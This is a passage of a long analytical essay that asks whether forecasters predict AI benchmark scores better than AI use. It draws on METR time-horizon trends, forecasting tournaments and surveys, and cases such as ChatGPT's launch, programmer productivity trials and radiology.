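In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that an S-curve, which eventually levels off, fitted METR's data at least as well as an exponential. They used the 15 leading models METR had measured, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025). Their S-curve stopped accelerating on 6 June 2025, and its average squared error was less than a tenth of the exponential's.

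The way that comparison was set up favours the S-curve. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so an error by a factor of two counts equally for a weak model and a strong one. Ge and colleagues fitted the horizon itself, so the early models, which could do only very short tasks, had little effect on the fit. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair.

They also proposed a model in which a system's ability is the product of two parts that each follow an S-curve. One part is the base model, and the other is *reasoning*, which means working through a problem in steps before answering. One part can speed up as the other slows down, so the total can look exponential for years. This model's forecast stays close to METR's projection until about July 2026 and then levels off, unless there is another breakthrough.

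Later measurements contradict both curves. An S-curve is halfway to its ceiling when it stops accelerating. GPT-5 came out two months after that point, so the simple curve's ceiling was at most twice GPT-5's figure, or roughly four and a half hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released early in 2026. Even the low end of the 95% interval, 5.3 hours, is above the ceiling. The two-part curve matched the measurements for longer, but the November figures show no sign of the levelling it predicted.

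METR's original exponential erred in the other direction. It had the right shape, but its rate was much too slow. Starting from GPT-5 in August 2025, a doubling every seven months gives about 10 hours by November 2026, a quarter of a 40-hour week. A doubling every 3.6 months gives about 41 hours.

Adjusting the trend by judgment made this forecast more accurate, but it was still too low. In January 2026, Cotra calculated that the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She suspected that progress had sped up, so she chose a median of 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By November, the horizon had reached roughly 40 hours.

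These comparisons are rough because long tasks are hard to measure. The top of Cotra's interval for Opus 4.6 was 66 hours, 12 times the bottom, and a 12-fold gap equals about 13 months of progress at the latest rate. METR (2026) explained in March that correcting a single modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. In May 2026, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the November update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update added much longer tasks, which could account for a small part of the apparent speed-up.

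The exponential trend could still slow. METR rejects fitting an S-curve because the early part of one looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. For the same reason, a good exponential fit can't show that there is no ceiling.

Most AI benchmarks are even harder to extrapolate. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning top models score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. In Farmer and Lafond's formula, cutting the data from ten years to two raises the error variance of a five-year forecast from 7.5*s*² to 17.5*s*². METR's series is unusually useful because it goes back to 2019.

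### What a longer horizon says about use

METR's tasks have clear instructions and success criteria that a computer can check, while much paid work has neither. METR also says its horizons are closer to what a new hire or outside contractor could do in that time than to what an experienced employee could. A one-week horizon is therefore no reason to expect that a model could replace an employee for a week.

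*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's trend in the length of tasks AI can complete with data that OpenAI and Google have published on AI use in their own work. At an 80% success rate, METR's trend implied task lengths 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are doubtful because Naam inferred the METR-style figures from a general capability index, and because staff may give a model tasks that nobody could complete. Even a gap one-tenth as large would still matter to a company deciding how to use AI.

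Forecasters most need to know whether the gap is constant. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if it stayed the same, real work would trail the trend by about 18 months. But Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolation implied. If that continues, forecasters won't be able to predict useful work by adding a fixed delay to METR's trend.

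Tests of messier tasks support the same conclusion. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research organization Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. None met its standard for employees, including the two that led its capability index. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that in METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful.

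Calling AI progress exponential is also problematic. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that AI ability has no scale on which each unit means the same improvement, as each degree does on a thermometer. The horizon in hours is growing exponentially, but going from one hour to two may be a larger or smaller step in usefulness than going from 20 to 40.

A trend line can still help estimate how long a particular objection to AI will last. If a firm avoids AI only because models fail at checkable tasks that take longer than a day, METR's trend gives a reasonable estimate of when that will change. It can't show whether the firm has other objections, or whether anyone will reorganize the work. Similarly, a perfect forecast in 1900 of electric motor prices would not have shown when factory owners would replace their buildings.

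An experiment can better show whether a capability matters by measuring what people produce with it. METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned participants to one of two AI models and gave everyone eight hours to make the same program run faster. People with the newer model, Claude Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the difference arose because better workers chose the better model. But the study covered only one task with an easily measured result, and faster programming may only leave more code waiting for reviewers who work no faster than before.

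A better test would repeat the experiment with each new generation of models, assign whole teams instead of individuals, and have customers or outside experts judge the work without knowing which model each team used. Before each round, the researchers would write down how much more they expected teams to produce for each doubling of the time horizon. If output rose by a similar proportion with each doubling, METR's trend could be used to forecast output. If the gains shrank as the horizon kept doubling, people would have to forecast AI's usefulness separately from its test results.

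## Whether forecasters who predict AI test scores also predict AI use

If people have to forecast AI's usefulness separately from its test results, it matters how well they forecast each. Since 2022, several groups of forecasters have made numerical predictions of both, and some of the dates have passed, so we can check those predictions.

### What forecasters expected in 2022

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part in the tournament between June and October 2022. They forecast threats to humanity, such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to change each other's minds. Some were specialists in these subjects, and others were *superforecasters*, people with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an answer.

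The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities the two groups assigned to four AI outcomes that later occurred. Three were scores on the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (academic knowledge) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

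| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A low probability for something that happened is not always a mistake. If these figures are the chances people gave to a result at least that good, an unbiased forecaster would average about 50% over many such questions. The experts were well below that, and the superforecasters far below it. But the four outcomes are not independent tests, because better language models raised all of them at once. Each group may have made one large mistake instead of four. The tournament also ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

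Sarma and colleagues report that AI experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on tests such as MATH in an earlier exercise. The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected those forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023.

The forecasters in the 2022 tournament made the opposite error about two climate technologies, which progressed more slowly than they predicted. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly out of the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000.

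In all six cases the superforecasters expected less progress than the experts did, which made their forecasts less accurate than the experts' on AI and more accurate on climate. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

The amount of carbon dioxide captured depends on how many plants people pay to build, so forecasting it is closer to forecasting use than performance. The experts' median forecast was 60 times too high, which hints that use is hard to predict. But the four AI outcomes are all tests or competitions, so they can't show how well the same people would have predicted AI use.

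Neither individual experts nor individual superforecasters beat a no-change forecast or a simple extrapolation of the current trend. The institute explains that both methods suited many of the questions, which were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. A no-change forecast would have done badly on MATH, however. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change forecast and none that they beat the trend extrapolation.

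### Seven questions about 2025

AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked the same people about both test scores and consequences. Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast where AI would be at the end of the year. Epoch AI published the results, which include five benchmarks and two measures of AI's wider effects:

- RE-Bench, seven open-ended problems in machine learning, on which a score of 1 matches human experts
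- SWE-Bench Verified, real faults in Python software
- Cybench, tasks from professional hacking competitions
- OSWorld, simple jobs on a computer, such as adding page numbers to a document
- FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems with checkable answers
- the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI
- the share of Americans who name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem.

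These quantities have different units, so it is hard to say which forecast was worst. The last column below shows the median forecast's error as a percentage of the error from assuming no change. A perfect forecast scores 0%, and a forecast worse than assuming no change scores above 100%.

| Question | Value at the start | Median forecast | Result | Error compared with no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
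| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 6% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 77% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 43% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 26% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 4% |
| Revenue | $6.4 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 60% |
| Public concern | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 786% |

The last column only partly supports the usual summary that these forecasters were right about benchmarks and wrong about the real world. Revenue was nearly twice the forecast, but on this measure the error falls between those for Cybench and SWE-Bench Verified. The Cybench error looks smaller partly because a percentage can't exceed 100. Forecasters expected the best system to fail 38% of the Cybench tasks and it failed 18%, so they were also off by a factor of about two on the failure rate.

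The FrontierMath forecast was also less impressive than it looks. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the record on FrontierMath jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was around 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and around 10% above it afterwards. The overall median was almost exactly right because it fell between these two medians. The announcement also affects the comparison for SWE-Bench Verified. Using the earlier record of 55% as the baseline reduces the error on that benchmark from 77% of the no-change error to 27%.

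Some participants also gave a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. On the five benchmarks, about 81% of these ranges contained it, close to the expected 80%. The share was 73% for public concern and only 58% for revenue. This is better evidence that the consequences were harder to predict, because it accounts for how uncertain people said they were. However, all 111 revenue ranges were guesses at the same number, so one extraordinary year could make many of them wrong at once.

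### Old figures and unusual forecasters

Part of the revenue error came from the survey itself. AI Digest told participants that the three companies' revenue was $4.7 billion, a figure that used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic alone were at about $6.4 billion.

The median forecast was 3.4 times the outdated revenue figure that participants saw. Applying the same multiple to the updated figure of $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion. Epoch AI corrects the forecast more cautiously, noting that many participants wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple. That would have given at most $19.2 billion. The old figure therefore explains between a fifth and two-fifths of the error. The rest came from revenue growing about 4.8-fold in a year, which hardly anyone expected.

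A few people may also have forecast total revenue for 2025 instead of the annualized rate at the end of the year, which would have made their forecasts lower. Of the 33 who explained their reasoning, nine clearly used the annualized rate and two clearly used the full year, so this probably mattered less.

Neither revenue nor public concern is a very good measure of how much AI matters. Revenue can rise because customers pay more, and it leaves out people who use free versions. The polling question is a worse measure, because someone can use AI all day, or worry about it a great deal, and still name the cost of living as the country's most important problem. Epoch AI suspects that many participants picked a small round number, such as 1% or 2%, for that question.

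AI Digest had also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. Participants gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% every time. A fourth forecast, on persuasion, had no result because OpenAI dropped the category. These ratings fall between capability and consequence, since they depend on what a model can help people do and on how OpenAI judges that ability.

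The participants differed from typical forecasters. AI Digest recruited most of them through its newsletter and the social network X. Nearly three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience with AI, though most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would turn out extremely badly.

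It is hard to argue that these forecasters missed the growth in revenue because they underrated AI. They also expected far more public concern than there was, perhaps because they assumed others would come to share theirs. Their success with benchmarks may reflect their own traits as much as the predictability of benchmarks. The experts and superforecasters of 2022, who were much less enthusiastic about AI and had to forecast two or three years ahead instead of one, did badly on test scores. Within the AI Digest group, though, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as well as those who expected them later.

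The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has said that AI models are becoming more impressive at the rate optimists predict, but more useful only at the rate pessimists predict. Epoch AI thinks the survey largely supports this, with revenue as a possible exception. Revenue seems a large exception, because it was the survey's only direct evidence of what customers thought AI was worth.

AI Digest repeated the survey for 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invited people to predict benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and "uplift" (how much AI helps people with their work). Entries closed on 25 January, and AI Digest had not published results by early December. The uplift question should be especially useful because it comes closer to measuring AI's practical effects than anything in the 2025 survey.

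### A record that points the other way

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, makes about ten predictions each year and grades them in the next edition. Of the 69 graded since 2018, it counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. In July 2026 it divided the 59 graded by then into topics. Predictions about industry, which it describes as covering adoption, products and company behaviour, scored 75%, with half marks for partly correct ones. Predictions about research scored 63%. One might expect the opposite if use were much harder to predict than technical progress.

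The difference is too small to mean much, since it rests on 10 industry predictions and 16 research ones. The latest grades, in the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), include one more industry prediction, which was wrong. That alone lowers the industry score to 68%, against 64% for research.

Most of the industry predictions are not about use either. Several concern funding, business deals or the founding of a company. Perhaps five of the 11 are about how much people would use something, and four of those came true:

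- one large company outside the technology giants would adopt privacy-preserving machine learning
- no self-driving car company would drive more than 15 million miles in 2019
- new tools for generating audio would attract 100,000 developers
- an app made by someone who couldn't code would go viral.

These were fairly easy tests. One adopter or one popular app was enough to confirm a prediction. The dismissal of self-driving cars was correct, at least for a year, because the busiest company drove only about a tenth of the distance the prediction allowed. The writers did worse when they predicted market share. They expected a major retailer to report that more than 5% of its online sales came from AI agents, but could not establish that one had. They also expected JAX, a programming framework, to grow from 1% to 5% of new software projects, but its share stayed below 1%. Two predictions prove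 very little, but asking about market share comes closer to measuring how much a technology matters than asking whether anyone will adopt it.

The writers also grade their own predictions, sometimes generously. In 2021 they predicted that a new kind of image-recognition model would match the best existing one with a tenth of its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They marked this prediction correct, although the model they cite as proof had about a fifth as many parameters and scored slightly lower. They publish a reason for every grade, so readers can find such cases.

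### The expert panel

The most ambitious attempt to forecast both AI test scores and AI use is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of leading AI companies, and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Participants usually give a range as well as a median.

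The panel's forecasts of AI capabilities have repeatedly been too low. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best system to score 14% in 2026 on the hardest part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented that this meant five problems out of 15. The four best earlier models had solved only one each, but together they had solved three different problems. AI therefore improved less than the scores suggest, though the forecast was still much too low.

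In another round, panellists predicted when AI would beat superforecasters on a forecasting test called ForecastBench. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives median predictions of 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the institute announced in July 2026 that AI had probably drawn level with skilled humans. The panellists were asked when AI would beat superforecasters, so the event they predicted may not have happened yet. A year earlier, de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written that language models couldn't compete with the best humans.

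The panel also forecast METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. METR's 50% horizon had reached roughly 40 hours by November, so the 80% horizon has very probably passed the forecasts.

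Extrapolating METR's original trend would have produced the same error, although the error looks like a failure of judgment. A doubling every seven months from 1.5 hours in April gives about 3.4 hours by the end of December, which matches the experts' median. Whether or not the experts did this calculation, they expected the old rate to continue when progress had already sped up.

### Two Millennium Prize problems

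The panel's largest surprise was in mathematics. In August and September 2025, the institute asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems. The prizes, which began in 2000, offered $1 million for each of seven famous open questions, and mathematicians had solved only one. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the experts put the chance at 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

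Two more problems were solved within 15 months. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented an AI system's solution to a question about the equations of fluid flow, with a proof checked in the programming language Lean. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge guided the search, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that two organizations that support Lean endorsed the proof the next day.

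The doubtful experts had given sensible reasons. Some relied on the base rate of one solution in 25 years. Others thought that winning school competitions was too different from solving a problem that could occupy a whole career. Still others thought that AI could apply known methods but not invent the new concepts these problems would need. The more confident experts pointed to AI's olympiad medals and to a statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one of the problems.

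Many doubtful panellists also pointed to the prize rules, which require a wait of at least two years after publication. They thought this made 2027, and even 2030, almost impossible, so the 10% may understate the chance they gave to the mathematics itself being done in time. The 10% is also an average position among experts who disagreed widely. A quarter of them saw at least an even chance by 2030, while another quarter put it at 10% or less.

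Even people who had seen the system at work were surprised. OpenAI had its model attempt all six remaining Millennium Prize problems a week before it announced the Navier–Stokes result. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

Alpöge released his proof as about 17 million lines of code, with no paper to explain it. A forecaster who had correctly predicted the proof would still have to guess how soon mathematicians could learn anything from it.

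### Forecasts of use that are still open

The institute chose some of these examples for its articles because they were striking, so they are not a fair sample of the panel's accuracy. But although capability has repeatedly beaten the panel's expectations, its members think AI only a little more important than they did. The institute asks them to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, devised by the writer Nate Silver, on which 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Among people who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

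That could be stubbornness, or a reasonable belief that better scores don't change much by themselves. Nobody can tell yet, because the panel's main forecasts of use are for 2030. The median expert expects that by then:

- people in the United States will use generative AI in 18% of their working hours
- driverless cars will provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips
- 15% of adults will turn to AI every day for companionship or emotional support, up from 6%.

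For comparison, the same experts expected a FrontierMath score of 75% by 2030.

Like AI Digest's revenue question, the question about working hours gave forecasters an outdated figure. The institute told panellists that generative AI assisted 2% of working hours, based on an early version of a study. A later version put the figure between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. Panellists who expected a ninefold rise from 2% to 18% might have said 37% if they had seen the midpoint. If actual use exceeds 18%, the outdated figure will partly explain why the forecast was too low.

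Questions about consequences are also harder to word than questions about benchmark scores, which seldom lead to disputes over whether the forecast event happened. In May and June 2026 the panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that on 12 June, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. This did not count because Anthropic had already released them, though most people would probably say that something very similar to the forecast event had happened.

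### How to settle it

So far, AI forecasts give only weak support to the claim that use is harder to predict than test scores. Only one of these exercises asked the same people both kinds of question and has results for both, and it had only two measures of AI's consequences. The older collections, in which graders separated what a technology could do from how it would affect society, are still better evidence. The AI record does suggest that errors about scores are more consistently in one direction than errors about consequences. Forecasts of scores have mostly been too low, so raising them would usually have helped. Revenue was higher than people expected and public concern was lower, so no single adjustment would have corrected both forecasts.

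A quick test could use existing forecasts. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. Events generally happened about as often as the forecasts implied, though there were consistent errors in some important areas. Researchers could take the AI questions from such a collection, label each one as about capability or use before looking at the outcome, and compare the forecast errors between the two groups. The weakness is that platform users choose which questions to answer, and the questions about use may be harder.

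A new survey could avoid that by asking every participant the same pairs of questions. One pair might cover the best score on a programming benchmark and the share of programmers' working hours in which they use AI. Another might cover a score on medical diagnosis and the share of diagnoses in which a doctor consults an AI system. The questions in each pair would have the same deadline, and participants would see current figures for both. The researchers would then compare each median forecast with a trend line and check how often participants' 80% ranges contained the actual result. They would need to repeat the survey for several years, because a single breakthrough can raise every score in one year.

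Even if forecasters were clearly better at predicting test scores than use, the reason could be either that use is harder to predict, because it depends on complements and on other people's decisions, or that forecasters have worse data about it. Epoch AI leans towards the second explanation for the 2025 survey, and suggests collecting more real-world figures. Researchers could test this by giving a random half of the participants a detailed history of each measure of use, as long and as recent as the one they have for benchmarks. If those participants predicted use as accurately as test scores, better statistics would solve most of the problem.

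## AI applications whose importance was misjudged

Most forecasts of how people will use AI by 2030 cannot be checked yet, but some older predictions about particular applications can. The best-known errors go in both directions. OpenAI underestimated ChatGPT, and a famous study of automation underestimated how much AI would affect programming. Other people expected too much of AI in radiology, driverless cars and election deepfakes, or expected it too soon. These cases are famous because somebody was badly wrong, so they do not show how often people misjudge AI or which error is more common, but they can show which part of a forecast failed.

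### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". OpenAI (2022) said it wanted users' feedback and hoped to learn about the model's strengths and weaknesses. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) quotes a press account in which some employees bet on how many people would try it in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT reached a million users in five days and had about 800 million weekly users by late 2025.

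Willison (2025) collects other accounts of the launch. According to one, OpenAI had set the chatbot aside that autumn to work on versions for particular fields, and returned to it only when those versions failed to catch on among its own staff. John Schulman, one of the company's founders, expected ChatGPT to gain a much smaller following than it did. According to Business Insider, Greg Brockman, another founder, recalled that the team expected the next model, GPT-4, to cause the real excitement.

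The underlying technology was not new to OpenAI's staff, although they were still looking for flaws in it. Heaven reports in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* that they saw ChatGPT as a preview of a more polished version of two-year-old technology, and did not want to oversell it as a fundamental advance. They were right that it was not one, but they did not foresee how many people would want a language model once they could simply talk to it. The free chat page was a complement that the older models had lacked.

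This supports only a mild form of the view that observers dismiss what later matters. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was already predicting that models like ChatGPT would become important to how people use computers, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*. He and his colleagues underrated one product rather than the whole field. Network effects explain little of the error, since a chatbot is useful even to someone who knows no other users. The staff's memories are fairly credible, because hindsight bias would have led them to remember expecting a success.

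### Programming as a safe occupation

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated the probability that computers could take over each of 702 US occupations, perhaps within a decade or two. They labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, then used a statistical model to rate all 702 from data on how much dexterity, creativity and social intelligence each one requires. The estimate was 89% for taxi drivers, 48% for computer programmers and 4% for developers of application software.

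Recent studies rank programming very differently from the 2013 ranking. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) cites two that put software development among the occupations most exposed to AI, and calls software by far the most advanced application of generative AI to date. Exposure measures how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up, not the risk of losing the job, and an exposed developer may simply get more done. But by 2026 AI agents could take on a programming task and submit the finished code for review, while nearly all taxis still had drivers, so the 2013 ranking had at least the order of these two occupations wrong.

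Frey and Osborne mainly asked whether automating a job was feasible, and they underrated the feasibility of automating software work because they expected creative work to resist computers longest. They did mention that algorithms might eventually learn to write programs to a person's specification, but their ranking hardly reflected this. Their study supports the dismissal view on programming. Their forecast for driving looks too optimistic so far, although the two decades it covers do not end until 2033.

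### Whether AI makes programmers faster

By 2025 it was clear that AI could write code, but not how much this helped skilled programmers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial for METR that tested this. Sixteen developers supplied 246 real tasks from large, mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years.

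Before each task, the developer forecast how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. The researchers also gave 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts a detailed description of the trial and offered to pay them for accurate forecasts of the result.

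| Forecast or measurement | Change in time per task when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' own estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

AI slowed the developers down, but they still believed it had sped them up. They misjudged only the difference AI would make. In general they judged time reasonably well, and their forecasts of how long a task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times.

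The slowdown probably had several causes. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. They also knew their projects so well that the AI often had little to add. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to small new projects, unfamiliar code or later models. The study had only 16 developers, so the size of the slowdown is also uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

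The forecasters overestimated how much AI would change the work, but not how well it scored on tests. This finding supports the view that people expect too much too soon, though it may have gone out of date within a year.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals range from a speed-up to a 9% slowdown, so the trial does not firmly establish that AI helped either group.

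The people and tasks missing from the trial are a bigger problem. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk doing them without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI halves the time for four and makes no difference to the other six, so it saves 20% of the total. If the developer keeps those four out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

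Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they could not use AI, and others found it hard to report their hours because they did something else while an AI agent worked. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, and more than the trial measured, but it can't say how much. The trial also becomes less informative as AI becomes more useful, because fewer people will agree to work without it.

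Asking people directly avoids this problem but brings back the one from the first trial. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI had tripled their speed and multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2, depending on the wording of the question. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of value. Seven respondents gave at least two answers of tenfold or more. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated.

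### More code than software

Writing code faster changes little unless the code becomes something people use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Together, the tools raised the number of commits (recorded changes to a program) by 180%, projects by 50% and software releases by 30%. Eastwood points out in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the figure for releases excludes any effect from fully autonomous agents, since they can't release software themselves.

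The gains shrink because people still have to review the code, test it and decide what to release. Their work is a complement to the AI's. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the *elasticity of substitution* between the two is 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for human effort at the next stage. If code *X* and human effort *H* have equal weight (an assumption made here only to keep the example simple), output is

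*Y* = (½*X*^(−3) + ½*H*^(−3))^(−1/3)

If both inputs start at 1, raising *X* to 2.8, a 180% increase, raises output by only 24%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by no more than 26%. Once *X* reaches 2.8, further improvement in writing code adds almost nothing to output, so large gains would have to come from faster reviewing or testing.

Users may be a second bottleneck. The number of new apps has risen in most of the four large marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four. A growing share of new apps don't attract even a modest audience. Either many of them are not very good, or people need time to discover them, and we can't tell which from the data.

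This is some of the best evidence for the position that AI is a normal technology, whose effects depend on how fast the work around it changes. But the study leaves out most of the software that companies write for their own use, and developers who adopt AI may differ from the others in ways that the matching missed. A 30% rise in releases is also a large effect for tools that were only a few years old. A study described in Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* estimated that AI had raised programmers' productivity by just 3.6% by the end of 2024, with all of the gain going to experienced programmers. That is hard to reconcile with the slowdown METR found, unless the difference is explained by how unusually well the developers METR studied knew their own projects.

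### How many businesses use AI

Outside software, AI use is widespread but mostly light. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) cites a Census Bureau survey in which a quarter of US businesses use AI, as do more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) reports that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily.

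The Census and Gallup figures are compatible because the Census figure counts a corner shop and a bank as one business each, and employees may use AI at a firm that has never officially adopted it. Neither figure shows how much the work has changed. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* comes closer by asking companies about their profits. Only 37% reported any effect of AI on operating profit, and that share had stopped growing. These surveys could be cited to support either a forecast of rapid adoption or a forecast that adoption would change little at first.

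### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it completely obvious that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, though he added that "it might be 10 years", as The New Republic reports. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, distinguishes Hinton's prediction that AI would take over image-based diagnosis from his advice to stop training radiologists. The prediction concerned performance, which was Hinton's field, but the advice also depended on what hospitals, insurers and patients would do.

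The prediction soon proved partly right. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* reports that in 2017 a model called CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But most such models look for one condition in one type of scan, and their accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points at a hospital that did not supply their training data.

General-purpose AI models can try to read any scan, but by mid-2026 they were not reliable enough. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) compared many systems with three radiologists, who were more accurate than all of them. Some systems answered questions correctly without using the X-ray, so a good test score did not always mean that a model could read X-rays. In the *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), general-purpose models failed every paper in mock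 versions of a British radiology exam. That report comes from the developer of a competing specialized model and used a strict pass mark for at least part of the exam. Both studies predate the strongest models of late 2026.

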